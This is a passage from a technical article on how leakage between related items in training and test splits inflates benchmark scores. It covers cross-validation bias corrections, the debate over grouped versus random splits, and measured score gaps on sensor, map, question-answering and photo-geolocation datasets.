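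The case is weaker when related items share facts but not wording. In the *FictionalQA* experiment, training on texts about an event did not detectably help a model answer questions about that event more than questions about other events. A model may fail to connect a report of the deal with a question about the vote, in which case the leakage rate of 99.84% would raise the score little. Nobody can tell from the split alone whether this happens, and a stronger model may make a connection that a weaker one missed.

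### Whether the advantage is there in use

A hospital that monitors the same patients for years will often have earlier recordings of a current patient. If the model will have related recordings like these when it is used, there may be no reason to withhold them when testing it.

According to Rabinowicz and Rosset's criterion, cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of the error if a held-out item is related to the training data exactly as a future item will be. The loss on an item depends only on the item and the training data. If this pair has the same joint distribution in the test as in use, the loss has the same distribution too, and so the same average. The argument doesn't depend on the choice of model or, as Yuval and Rosset (2025) point out in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, on the choice of loss.

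Correlation within a dataset doesn't by itself make a random split wrong, although Rabinowicz and Rosset complain that researchers often assume it does. A random split suits new readings from patients already in the training data, if those readings come from the same period as the old ones. Ordinary cross-validation can also overstate the error. This happens when the training items are independent of each other but future items will come from cities already in the training data, because the held-out items then have no related items to train on.

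The news benchmark fails the criterion even if the model will keep answering questions about the same port. Just before a real vote, the model could have learned from last year's dispute but not from the deal that ends the current one, whereas a random split lets it train on both.

### The bias as a difference between two covariances

When the criterion fails, the size of the error depends on how closely predictions follow answers in the test compared with how closely they will follow them in use. For squared error, Rabinowicz and Rosset's result comes down to

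$$w=2\left[\operatorname{Cov}(\hat y_{\text{cv}},y_{\text{cv}})-\operatorname{Cov}(\hat y_{\text{new}},y_{\text{new}})\right]$$

The bias $w$ is the expected error in use minus the expected cross-validation error, so a positive $w$ means that cross-validation underestimates the error in use. $y_{\text{cv}}$ is the answer to a held-out item and $\hat y_{\text{cv}}$ is the model's prediction of it, while $y_{\text{new}}$ and $\hat y_{\text{new}}$ are the answer and prediction for an item in use. $\operatorname{Cov}$ is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. It is calculated with the input features held fixed and then averaged over them, so it includes only the shared variation between prediction and answer that the inputs don't explain.

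The formula comes from expanding the squared error into $y^2-2y\hat y+\hat y^2$ and subtracting the average error in the test from the average error in use. If single answers have the same distribution in both settings, the averages of $y^2$ cancel. If the predictions do too, the averages of $\hat y^2$ also cancel. Only the terms in $y\hat y$ remain, and because the means agree, the difference between the averages of $y\hat y$ equals the difference between the covariances of $y$ and $\hat y$.

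The example with errors of 1.2 and 2.0 violates the assumption about predictions. The best prediction for an item with four siblings has a variance of 0.8 across groups, while the best prediction for a new group is always 0. The covariance between prediction and answer is 0.8 with siblings and 0 without, so the formula gives $w=1.6$, twice the true gap of 0.8. Adding 1.6 to 1.2 gives 2.8, which is the error of a different predictor, one that bases its predictions for a new story on siblings from an unrelated story, so that they still have a variance of 0.8.

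The formula also applies to a model that ignores groups. Take ten groups of five items, hold out one item, and predict it by the average of the other 49. Four of these are siblings of the held-out item. Each has a weight of 1/49 in the average and a covariance of 1 with the answer, so the covariance between prediction and answer is $4/49\approx0.08$. For an item from a new group, it is zero. Hence $w\approx0.16$, with cross-validation reporting an error of 1.96 when the error on new groups is 2.12. The model cannot tell groups apart, but its average includes the held-out item's siblings and is therefore closer to that group's values. Rabinowicz and Rosset make the same point about regressions that don't use group effects to predict. With 200 groups of five, the bias shrinks to 0.008 because each group has little effect on the average.

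*Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) proves a related result for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. If the data are Gaussian and the noise has the same correlations as the inputs, the error on a test point that is correlated with the training data is always lower than on one that isn't. In the paper's experiments, the error on the correlated point was close to $1-\rho$ times the error on the uncorrelated one, where $\rho$ is the share of the test point's variance that is predictable from the training points. For example, if the correlation between two points $\tau$ steps apart in a time series is $e^{-\tau/100}$, then five steps after the end of the training data, $\rho=e^{-0.1}\approx0.90$, and the error is about a tenth of the error on a point far in the future.

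Benchmarks more often count right and wrong answers than squared errors. Yuval and Rosset extend the formula to any loss that one can write as

$$L(y,\hat y)=L_1(\hat y)-L_2(\hat y)\,y+L_3(y)$$

where $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ can be any functions. Only the middle term involves both the answer and the prediction, so the bias is the difference between the covariances of $L_2(\hat y)$ with $y$. In squared error, $L_2(\hat y)=2\hat y$, which gives back the formula above. Every loss for yes/no questions has this form. For the plain error rate, with answers coded 0 and 1, $L_2(\hat y)=2\hat y-1$, and the formula for $w$ is the same as for squared error.

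Suppose half of all strike votes pass and the model predicts "strike" half the time, both in the test and in use. If it gets 90% of held-out votes right, the covariance between prediction and outcome is 0.20. If it gets 60% right in new disputes, the covariance is 0.05. Twice the difference is 0.30, so the test score overstates the model's accuracy in new disputes by 30 percentage points.

### Correcting the score

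Adding an estimate of $w$ to the cross-validation error gives what Rabinowicz and Rosset call $CV_c$. For models whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training answers, one estimates $w$ as in the example with 49 items. For each held-out item, one multiplies the weight of each training answer by that answer's covariance with the held-out answer and adds up the products. One then averages these sums over all held-out items and doubles the result. If future items will share some group effects with the training data, one leaves the covariance due to those effects out of the sum. The covariances are usually unknown, so one has to estimate from the data how much groups differ and how noisy single items are.

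Other models don't give such weights. For them, Yuval and Rosset simulate. When future items will come from entirely new groups, the procedure is:

1. Fit a model with an explicit group effect and estimate how strongly groups vary.
2. Keep the real inputs, but draw new group effects and new answers from the fitted model.
3. Train on the simulated answers without the held-out part, and predict that part.
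4. Repeat many times, and compute the covariance between $L_2$ of the predictions and the simulated answers.

Retraining a large neural network hundreds of times is rarely practical. Yuval and Rosset propose either starting each retraining from the finished network's weights and stopping early, or freezing every layer except the last and approximating how that layer would change. They expect both shortcuts to underestimate the bias, because a network that can change only a little can't fit the simulated answers as closely as one trained from scratch.

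The correction did well in simulations. In one by Rabinowicz and Rosset, with 400 observations in nested groups, the true error was 60.0 and the corrected estimate, $CV_c$, averaged 60.1, whether they supplied the variances or estimated them. Ordinary cross-validation underestimated the error. However, the corrected estimates had a standard deviation of 12 to 13 across simulated datasets, so a single estimate could easily be off by a fifth.

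They also fitted three models to the purchases of 100 shoppers and tested them on 900 others. The smallest model, which used only the product category, predicted new shoppers best. $CV_c$ selected this model, while ordinary cross-validation selected one that also included details such as age and gender. Leakage does not always favour the more complex model, however. In their data on Californian house prices, ordinary cross-validation was less overoptimistic about the largest model than about the smaller ones.

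In a simulation with yes/no answers, Yuval and Rosset found that ordinary cross-validation ranked three models in the reverse of their true order, while the corrected version ranked them correctly. They also trained an image network to detect smiles in photographs of 100 celebrities and tested it on 900 other people. The last-layer shortcut recovered most of the bias. On Airbnb listings grouped by city block, the early-stopping shortcut worked better for the error rate than for cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes. The true cross-entropy was occasionally very high, and the correction didn't capture this well.

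All of this depends on correctly describing which items are related and how strongly. It also requires future items to resemble the old ones individually, so a benchmark of port strikes won't work for a model that will be used on bank failures.

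## When a shared source is not leakage

A grouped split, which keeps related items on the same side, can also give a misleading score. In the random-intercept example, if the model will have four siblings of each item when it is used, a grouped split gives an error of 2.0 when the real error is 1.2. Medical researchers and ecologists have argued over how often this happens. Much of their disagreement is about which future items the score should predict performance on.

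### New patients or known ones

Saeb and colleagues distinguish two uses of a clinical model. In diagnosis, the model is used on people it has no data on, so all of a person's records belong on one side of the split. In prognosis, it is used on a known patient over time, so it should be trained on that patient's earlier records and tested on later ones.

To show how the choice affects the score, they trained a random forest to identify activities such as sitting, walking and climbing stairs from phone recordings of 30 people. When they split by person and used only two people, training on one and testing on the other, the model got 27% of records wrong. With all 30 people, the error was 9% when they trained on half of them at a time and about 7% when they held out one at a time. When they split the records at random, the error was 2% with two people and stayed there as they added more. The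 lack of improvement is suspicious because data from more people should help a model that has to work on people it hasn't seen.

In their simulation, they could check both methods against the error on ten further simulated people. Splitting by person came close to it, and splitting by record gave errors that were far too low. They also reviewed 62 studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors, and found that 28 had split by record. The median reported error was 5.6% in those studies and 13.0% in the ones that split by person. (The two sets of studies worked on different problems, so the split needn't explain the whole difference.)

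Max Little, who reviewed the paper, disagrees in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. Suppose each record is produced by picking a person at random and then drawing a reading from that person's own distribution. The readings cluster by person, but no reading depends on any other. A random split then gives independent halves with the same distribution, which is all that ordinary cross-validation requires. A split by person gives halves with different distributions, and the model may do badly because training lacks part of the pattern it needed. As evidence, Little cites speech recordings from a Parkinson's study, in which successive readings from one person had an average correlation of only 0.06.

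The argument is valid if the people stay the same. In the random-intercept model, two readings from one person are also independent once that person's baseline $b_i$ is known. For a new patient, $b_i is unknown, and across patients the two readings have a correlation of 0.5. Little's figure would be near zero in both situations, because calculating a correlation within one person first removes that person's average. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, makes the distinction formally. If the model is for new patients, one averages the error over people as well as readings, which means keeping each person on one side of the split. If the model is for predicting a known patient's future, one holds the person fixed, and that person should appear on both sides.

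Little's point about missing patterns is partly right. With a split by person, the model is trained on fewer people than the final model will be, and in the phone data, going from 15 training people to 29 lowered the error from 9% to about 7%. So holding out half the people overstated the final model's error by about two percentage points, while splitting by record understated it by about five.

Little also warns that splitting by person doesn't remove other false clues. If all the healthy volunteers in a study are younger than the patients, a model can do well on people it hasn't seen by detecting age. Little recommends running both splits and, if there is an unexpected gap between the results, finding and fixing the cause, which seems sensible whichever side one takes.

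Saeb and colleagues reply that in a small group, a model could "diagnose" Parkinson's from the length of people's noses. They add that a random split is wrong for prognosis too, because the model trains on records made after the one it has to predict, which no doctor will have when making a prognosis.

### New landscapes or the same map

Ecologists measure forest biomass or the presence of a species at some sites, train a model on climate and satellite data, and use the model to fill in the rest of the map. Nearby sites tend to be alike, so under a random split many test sites closely resemble a training site. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, recommend dividing the data into blocks, such as regions of the map, and holding out whole blocks.

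One simulation used 100 artificial landscapes, each a grid of 50 by 50 cells. A random forest was trained on each landscape, and its average error on the other 99 was taken as the true error. Random splits within a landscape underestimated this error. Splits into blocks of cells gave much closer estimates, provided the blocks were substantially wider than the distance over which the model's errors were similar (about ten cells).

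They also modelled which habitats 43 satellite-tracked elk prefer. The model looked excellent when they split the position readings at random, and notably worse when they kept all of each elk's readings on the same side of the split. A stricter split, which also kept elk with overlapping home ranges together, made no further difference. That suggests the individual animal was the right unit to group by.

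Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, object that a map's accuracy is its average accuracy over all its cells, including those next to a training site. A test that leaves out these cells, which are easier to predict, gets the average wrong. In their simulation, they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, 928 by 1,642 km, as the truth. They trained a random forest on 500 cells and compared each validation method's estimate of the error with the real error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of placing the training cells.

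Random splits gave nearly unbiased error estimates when the training cells were spread over the area, but underestimated the error when the cells were clustered. The two spatial methods overestimated the error in all three cases. One of them removed every training cell within 350 km of the test cell, which discards a quarter of the map when the test cell is in the middle of the area.

Both teams compared their methods with a known truth but reached opposite conclusions. The results do not contradict each other, because Roberts and colleagues wanted to estimate the error on other landscapes, while Wadoux and colleagues wanted the error on the same map that supplied the training cells. Roberts and colleagues had already conceded that a random split may be fair if the model will only predict for the same places or individuals.

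Holding out a block can cause a problem even when the model is meant for new places. If the only mountains on the map lie in that block, the model must predict for mountains without having seen any, which Roberts and colleagues warn can make the error too high. Wadoux and colleagues see no way to avoid this when test sites are kept far from training sites, because that separation tends to cause it. Their solution is to draw a fresh random sample of test sites from the area to be mapped, with a known chance of selection for every site. The error estimate is then unbiased, however close the test sites are to training sites. For a benchmark, the equivalent would be a random sample of the questions people will put to the model, but benchmark makers rarely have one.

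Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, suggest giving up independence as a goal and imitating the intended use instead. One of the methods they favour works roughly like this:

1. For every place where the model will predict, measure the distance to the nearest training site.
2. Divide the training sites into folds so that the distances from held-out sites to the remaining sites have a similar distribution.
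3. Cross-validate with those folds.

The folds come out close to a random split if the training sites cover the map evenly, and more like blocks if the sites are clustered. When Linnenbrink and colleagues reran the Amazon simulation with additional sampling patterns, this method gave reliable estimates except when the model had to predict for an entirely separate region. In that case, every form of cross-validation they tried, including blocks, was too optimistic. A grouped split can still be too optimistic because it can't reproduce conditions that are missing from the whole collection.

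### Recognising a class or an individual

A test can imitate a benchmark's intended use only if its makers have stated that use, and many haven't. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* traces the 128 datasets of the UCR time-series archive to their origins and finds that the test set depends on the training set in 41 of them. In 17 of these, at least one test series is an exact copy of a training series. In the other 24, the training and test sets share sources, such as people or recordings. For another 65 datasets, the information needed to check is missing.

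Two of the 24 datasets come from one study, in which five people gripped objects while electrodes recorded their muscle activity. The task in the first dataset is to identify the type of grasp from a signal. A useful model has to do this for people who weren't in its training data, so each person's signals should be either all in the training set or all in the test set. In the archive, all five people have signals in both sets.

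The second dataset asks which of five people produced the signal. A model can't identify someone who is missing from its training data, so the training and test sets must contain the same people. The test signals should come from a new recording session, because otherwise the model may rely on how the electrodes sat that day. The study recorded each person in a single session, and the archive shuffles the repetitions from that session between training and test. The pig dataset in the audit's title has the same problem. The task is to tell which of 52 pigs a pressure trace belongs to, and the test traces are later pieces of the recordings used for training.

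Someone with a different use in mind from the auditors may reach a different verdict on a split. One flagged dataset contains gestures by four people wearing a smartwatch, with training data recorded on one occasion and test data on another. The auditors object that this split doesn't measure how well the model works for new wearers, and they point to a sister dataset with two people in the training set and the other two in the test set. But if each owner teaches the watch by performing the gestures a few times, the flagged split is the right one. The 24 flagged splits are therefore those that fail for the use the auditors thought relevant.

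Exact copies shared between training and test are sometimes acceptable. They are a fault in the *Crop* dataset, where 2,753 of 16,800 test series also occur in training. MiniRocket, a standard classifier, gets 99% of the copies right and 72% of the rest, but all the series are pixels from one satellite scene, and data from a farm elsewhere would contain no such copies. In *ElectricDevices*, most of the 208 copied series record days on which a device was simply on or off, so they may come from different households. New households will presumably produce such days too, and a test without them would be unrepresentative. The copies also don't raise the score. MiniRocket gets 37% of them right, against 75% of the rest, because some identical series carry different labels.

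### Reporting a score for each use

Instead of choosing one use, a benchmark can report several. Kvist, Lidman Hillbom and colleagues (2026), in *INTENT*, do this for models that predict which item a customer will click on, watch or buy next. They keep 10% of users out of training, set a cutoff date for each of five datasets, and note whether the item to predict occurred in training. This gives seven cells, each with its own score:

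| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Known user | seen items | seen items; new items |
| New user | seen items; new items | seen items; new items |

(There is no eighth cell because the events of known users before the cutoff are the training data, so all their items are seen.)

The best model depends on which users and items are being tested. When known users chose seen items after the cutoff, a neural network trained on sequences of past events did best on all five datasets. On purchases from the clothing retailer H&M, it scored twice as high as a rule based on popularity. It scored zero on new items because it can only rank items that appeared in training. For new items, a rule that predicts the user will repeat their last choice did best on four of the five datasets.

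The network did almost as well for new users as for known ones, with a difference of at most 4% after the cutoff. Kvist and colleagues say this comparison does not test whether users need to be kept apart, because none of the models in it stores anything about individual users. A model that learned a profile of each user could behave quite differently.

A drop between cells isn't necessarily due to leakage either. The network lost 25% to 68% of its score on seen items across the cutoff. But customers had also become harder to predict, since the rule that repeats the last choice, which learns nothing in training, lost 21% to 64% on three datasets.

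Separate cells settle the dispute over reporting, because Saeb and Little, or Roberts and Wadoux, could each read off the number they care about. Choosing a model also requires an estimate of what share of future questions will concern familiar sources. Suppose model A correctly answers 85% of questions about news stories it has trained on and 60% about new stories, while model B manages 80% and 70%. A is better if more than two thirds of the questions will concern familiar stories, and B is better if fewer do.

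Splitting the data into cells can also leave some cells with too few users. *INTENT* ranks models on a dataset only when the cell has at least 1,000 users, but one dataset has 75 in the cell for new users choosing new items before the cutoff. A benchmark can also separate only the sources that its makers recorded.

### Which split the strike chains need

The same consideration applies to splitting the 200 news chains. For each test item, the training set may include a related item only if the model could have learned from it by the time someone asks the test question. This applies the unbiasedness criterion from the previous section to each item separately.

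An analyst may ask a tool about disputes that have only just begun, at ports and factories that don't appear in its training data. The tool will have no related items to draw on, so to test this use, each chain must go entirely into one split.

Now take a tool that follows stories already under way. A newsroom retrains it every night on the day's reports. When an editor asks whom the government will name as mediator in the port dispute, the tool has already learned about the strike vote, the port closure and the factory that ran out of parts. These three items belong in training when the mediator item is in the test, and withholding them would make the tool look worse than it is. The deal has to stay out, because it hasn't happened yet. (Later reports on other stories can also give something away, which is a reason to add a time cutoff.)

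A random item split suits neither tool, because it usually puts the deal into training when the mediator item is in the test.

The first event of every story is new even to the newsroom's tool. If editors ask one question about each of the five events, a fifth of the questions concern new stories and the rest concern stories under way. The newsroom should score the two kinds of question separately and weight the results one to four. With those weights, model A scores 80% and model B 78%, so the newsroom should pick A, though B is the better choice for the analyst.

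How often the newsroom retrains the tool matters more than what its makers call it. If the newsroom retrains it only every three months, most three-week strikes will begin and end between two rounds of training. The tool's training data will then contain none of the earlier events in those strikes, so each chain should stay together in one split, even though the editors use the tool to follow stories. If they paste a summary of the strike so far into each question, the test item should include that summary too.

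Benchmark makers who don't know who will use their benchmark can't work out such weights. It is safer for them to keep each chain in a single split and say so next to the score, because readers of a result on "predicting news events" will probably expect it to hold for next year's strikes.

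## How much leakage between related items has been measured to add

Keeping each chain in one split usually produces lower scores than shuffling the items. In published comparisons the difference ranges from nothing to more than 40 points. Leakage may not account for all of it, because redrawing a split can also leave the model fewer items to train on or make the test items harder for other reasons. Older comparisons often changed several things at once, but a few recent ones change almost nothing except whether related items are in training.

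### Sensor windows

In activity recognition, the warning about leakage between neighbouring windows dates back to *Let's (not) stick together* by Hammerla and Plötz (2015). On two datasets, they replaced random cross-validation with a version that keeps neighbouring windows together. Performance fell significantly for a variety of input features and classifiers, particularly on long, repetitive activities. *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* by Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab (2019) raised the same concern about windows from the same person.

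Tello and colleagues trained the same kind of model twice on each of three datasets, once with a random split and once with a split grouped by date or person. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected.

| Dataset | Overlap of neighbouring windows | Groups | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan (motion sensors in a home) | 97% | dates | 95.2 | 56.6 |
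| PAMAP2 (sensors worn by 9 people) | 80% | people | 92.0 | 85.7 |
| MHEALTH (sensors worn by 10 people) | 50% | people | 98.0 | 85.8 |

PAMAP2 lost about half as much as MHEALTH despite having more overlap, so overlap alone doesn't explain the drops. On both datasets, the grouped test set consists of two people the model has never seen. People move differently, so the drop reflects both the loss of neighbouring windows and the difficulty of new people, and it depends a lot on which two people are tested. Milan's groups are days in one home, so unfamiliar people are an unlikely explanation for its drop of 38.5 points. A third of the Milan data is labelled "other", which covers everything between the annotated activities. The model got 94% of these windows right under the random split and 32% under the grouped one. It's hard to see what general pattern "other" could have, so the 94% probably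 reflects recognition of particular moments.

The warnings had limited effect. Tello and colleagues list 18 studies from 2017 to 2023 that cut recordings into windows and split the windows at random. Some of these studies also tested on people not in the training data, got lower scores, and attributed the whole difference to people's habits. Random splits don't always score higher, though. In one of the 18 studies, which used phone recordings of falls and daily activities, the random split gave higher accuracy in only 11 of 16 experiments with one type of input.

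### Streets and trivia questions

Researchers working on self-driving cars train models to map the lane dividers, road edges and crossings around a car from its camera images. Most of the data comes from two collections of drives, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Their official splits put each drive in only one split, but different drives pass through the same streets. Lilja, Fu and colleagues found in *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) that 79% to 86% of the validation and test frames in nuScenes, and 42% to 45% of those in Argoverse 2, lie within 5 metres of a training frame.

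Redrawing the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 splits so that training and test streets differ, but come from the same cities with a similar mix of neighbourhoods, lowered scores on both datasets. Scores are in mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the predicted lines are closer to the real ones. MapTRv2, the best camera-only model on nuScenes, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 there and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2.

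The test streets changed along with the training streets, so some of the drop could come from harder streets. Two other findings suggest that models memorized streets. A model trained on the official split drew road edges that were completely hidden from the cameras. Training MapTRv2 on four times as many nuScenes frames from the same drives, with about the same number of training steps, raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the official split, where training and test streets overlap, but by at most 0.7 on the new one.

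Lewis and colleagues didn't build a second split for their question-answering datasets. They scored published models separately on test questions with and without relatives in training. These are the results on Natural Questions, in percent of answers that match exactly:

| Model | All questions | Paraphrase in training | Only the answer in training | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD (reads retrieved Wikipedia passages) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
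| T5-11B (answers from memory) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART (answers from memory) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup of the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

A third of the test questions have a paraphrase in training, and they account for roughly 22 of BART's 26.5 points. A lookup method that returns the answer to the most similar training question does as well as BART on the full test set and beats it on one of the other two datasets.

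FiD's drop from 71.3 to 34.5 doesn't measure how much leakage added to its score, because questions that people ask repeatedly tend to be about well-known things and may be easier anyway. Finding out how much related training questions add requires removing them from the training set and testing on comparable questions.

### Seen items, new items and a clean split

The two measurements can differ greatly. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) uses 1.26 million purchase lines from the governments of California and Washington State. Each line has a short description, such as a brand of battery, and the task is to assign each line a code from a standard list of goods and services. Governments buy the same things repeatedly, so under a random split about 61% of test lines have a description that also occurs in the training set.

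On California's data, a simple word-based classifier (naive Bayes) got 56.0% of those repeated descriptions right and 31.9% of the new ones, a gap of 24 points. But when Gupta kept all lines with the same description on one side of the split, the classifier's overall score fell only from 45.9% to 40.8%. The random split added 0.8 to 8.6 points in all 24 combinations of three simple classifiers, four levels of detail in the codes and the two states.

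Gupta gives two reasons why the second number is smaller. A grouped split removes repeated descriptions from training but leaves similar ones that share words and brand names. Grouping also makes the training set more varied, which helps the classifier. A third reason is that the "new" lines under a random split are mostly things bought once or twice, whereas the grouped test set also includes common purchases. If a description occurs ten times, one of its test lines counts as new only if the other nine lines also land in the test set, which has a probability of $0.2^9$, or about one in two million.

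Which number to use depends on the application. Gupta sells a product that checks whether a customer has already coded an item and sends only the remaining lines to a model. In one month, reviewers at three pilot customers accepted 32.4% of the model's 1,084 suggestions, close to the 31.9% for new descriptions and well below 40.8%. Gupta calls this corroboration rather than validation, which seems right because no outsider checked the figures and the rates at the three customers differed by about nine points.

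### Experiments that change little else

*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the best controls of any comparison here. It studies models that guess where a photograph was taken. The OpenStreetView-5M benchmark keeps test images at least 1 km from training images and never divides a continuous sequence of pictures between splits. But grouping by sequence is too narrow to keep photographers separate, because the same person uploads pictures on many days, and 98% of the test images come from photographers who also have images in training.

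They built a training set without the test photographers. It was 18% smaller than the official one, so they also drew a control set of the same size at random, and tested all models on the same 126,972 images. These are the percentages of images that each model placed in the right country:

| Model | Official training set | Random control | Test photographers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLONK (generates a location) | 72.7 | 73.2 | 46.6 |
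| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 70.1 | 69.6 | 42.4 |
| QuadTree classifier | 60.5 | 59.3 | 20.3 |

The smaller training set made almost no difference, while removing the photographers from training lowered accuracy by 27 to 39 points. Part of that drop could be lost coverage, since some regions no longer had any training images, but the models still lost 25 to 36 points on test images from regions that had some. Jiang and colleagues found no drop in accuracy on the 77,148 official test images whose photographers stayed in training.

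For about half of the test images, the training image that the lookup model rated most similar was by the same photographer, and its country was right 93% of the time. Substituting the best match by someone else lowered this to 48%. Both lookup systems examined were more likely to pick pictures by the same photographer than equally similar pictures taken equally far from the test location, presumably because a photographer's camera and habits make their pictures recognizable.

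In a second benchmark, YFCC4k, direct and indirect leakage occur together, and the controls allow a separate estimate of each. The leading system, GeoRanker, placed 32.7% of the photographs within 1 km, but its database contained 467 of the 4,536 test photographs. With these removed, along with a random selection of other images to match sizes, it scored 25.1%. With all images by the test photographers removed, it scored 12.1%. The copies therefore added about 7.6 points, and the photographers' other pictures, which a check for copies alone would have missed, added a further 12.9. The second figure is a minimum because the researchers changed only the database, and the system's networks had still been trained on those photographers' pictures.

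Other well-controlled comparisons found much less. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), eight language models each summarised 4,206 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis, and a classifier predicted each sentence's emotion from the emojis. When the 33,648 summaries were split at random, almost every test summary had other summaries of the same sentence in training. The classifier's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each emotion) was 0.630 with this split and 0.598 when all eight summaries of a sentence were kept together. Sadab and Sakhawat repeated the comparison six times and found the difference statistically significant. They also report a gain of only 1.7 to 2.3 points for training shares from 50% to 90%, which seems inconsistent with the gain of about 3 points at 80%. The leakage probably added two to three points.

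*A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) reports a modest effect of leakage in medical images. Two leukaemia classifiers had AUCs of 0.920 and 0.916 when images were split at random, and 0.880 and 0.878 when each patient's images were kept in the same split.

The clearest null result comes from *E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware in which the task is to name the part. Shops reuse each other's product pictures, so a random split would have a leakage rate of 75%. The benchmark keeps each group of near-duplicates in one split and withholds 10,955 near-duplicates of test images. Putting these images back into training, with nothing else changed, raised the leakage rate from 0 to 37%, but accuracy stayed at 64.3%. Even on the 3,588 test photographs that now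 had a near-duplicate in training, accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 67.6%. Macro-F1 rose by 1.3 points, but the leaky version was a single training run.

### Why the gains differ so much

The leakage rate is a poor guide to the size of the effect:

| Test items | Relation to training items | Leakage rate | Model | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes streets | within 5 m | 79–86% | MapTRv2 | 46.5 |
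| Street-view photographs | same photographer | 98% | PLONK | 26.6 |
| Argoverse 2 streets | within 5 m | 42–45% | MapTRv2 | 10.1 |
| California purchases | same description | 61% | nearest neighbour | 8.6 |
| Emoji summaries | same sentence | nearly 100% | emotion classifier | about 3 |
| Hardware photographs, human labels | near-duplicate | 37% | ConvNeXt-T | under 0.1 |

(The scores behind these gains measure different things, so only large differences between rows mean much.)

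Two frames taken 5 metres apart show almost the same road, so the right answer for one is nearly right for the other. Two emoji summaries of one sentence share an emotion label, but the classifier sees only the emojis, which may not show that the summaries came from the same sentence.

*When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (2026) tested directly whether the shared source causes the gain, using pictures of single cervical cells cut from larger microscope images. A random split of the cells could also raise scores without leakage, by letting the model train on cells from more of the large images. The researchers separated the two explanations on SIPaKMeD, one of the two benchmarks. Scores rose when training included other cells from the test cell's own image, but not when it merely covered more images. Models still benefited from the shared source after the researchers had largely erased its measurable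 traces from the models' internal representations, so failing to find such traces is not evidence that a split is safe.

How much a random split raises the score depends on the model. On California's purchases it added 8.6 points for nearest-neighbour lookup, 5.1 for naive Bayes, 1.3 for a classifier that compares each line with the average of each category, and nothing for a rule that always guesses the most common code. This is the order one would expect, since lookup can return a repeated item's code directly, while averaging combines that item with others in its category. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), which compares leaky and clean runs on the same splits of eight datasets, found that duplicates distorted the scores of random forests more than those of logistic regression or nearest-neighbour models.

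A larger model may be able to memorise more without depending more on memory, so it doesn't necessarily gain more from leakage. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a survey of 2,047 datasets, reports that gains from copies depend on a model's capacity to fit individual items, and T5-11B did better than any other model on the paraphrased trivia questions. But DistilBERT, a language model with 67 million parameters, gained only 3.4 points from the random split of California's purchases, less than half as much as lookup. Gupta had expected the opposite. The leukaemia study used fixed image features and suggests that networks trained end to end would show larger gaps, but it didn't test this.

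In the random-intercept example, the first sibling brought most of the benefit. The emoji results are consistent with that, since raising the training share from 50% to 90% increased the average number of related summaries in training from 3.5 to 6.3 but barely changed the gain. On nuScenes, however, more frames of the same streets kept helping, perhaps because each one shows the road from a slightly different position.

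The effect of leakage also depends on how many different sources the training data covers. The leakage rate in Argoverse 2 is about half that in nuScenes, but the drop is less than a quarter as large. Argoverse 2 covers 17 square kilometres instead of 5, and a model trained on it does much better on new streets than one trained on nuScenes (55.2 against 26.2), so memorising old streets adds less to its score. Saeb and colleagues found the same tendency with simulated patients.

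**Label noise.** Lobandi and colleagues had a vision-language model label their training images and human annotators label the test set. Putting the near-duplicates back raised accuracy by less than 0.1 points when scored against the human labels, but by 3.0 points when scored against the model's labels for the test images. If the labelling model mislabels a network card as a RAID card, which controls a set of disks, it will probably mislabel a near-duplicate of the photograph the same way. A classifier that memorises the duplicate then repeats the error, which counts as correct under the model's labels and wrong under the human ones. If all of the 3.0-point gain came from the 37% of test images with a duplicate, accuracy on those images rose by about eight points, mostly because the classifier reproduced the labelling model's labels.

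Inconsistent labels can also limit how much a copy helps. Buyers in California often gave the same description different codes, and lookup got only 53% of repeated descriptions right. In Washington's data, where such conflicts are rare, it got 96% right. But lookup also did much better on new descriptions in Washington, so the random split added about 8 points in both states.

### Inflated scores and changed rankings

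There is strong evidence that related items raise scores. The effect appears in sensor data, images and text, and in the photograph study it remains after controlling for the size and coverage of the training set. There are exceptions, such as the hardware photographs with human labels. In Gupta's data, a classifier that compares averages of sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) sometimes did slightly better under the grouped split.

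Nobody can say how much leakage typically adds to a score. Researchers tend to run these comparisons where they already suspect a problem, so the published gaps are probably larger than average. Surveys of many datasets don't provide a typical figure either. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* points out that standard random cross-validation can't reveal leakage across groups because it breaks up the structure that would show it. Subtracting a standard amount from an old result wouldn't correct it, since leakage can add 1 point to one model's score and 9 to another's on the same data.

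There is less evidence that leakage changes how models rank, and the results conflict. On the street maps, every model scored much lower on the new split, but the order stayed largely the same. Some conclusions about design did change. For example, training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as well had seemed to help on nuScenes, but it brought no significant improvement on the new split. In Lewis and colleagues' results for Natural Questions, the five published models rank in the same order on questions with no overlap as on the whole test set.

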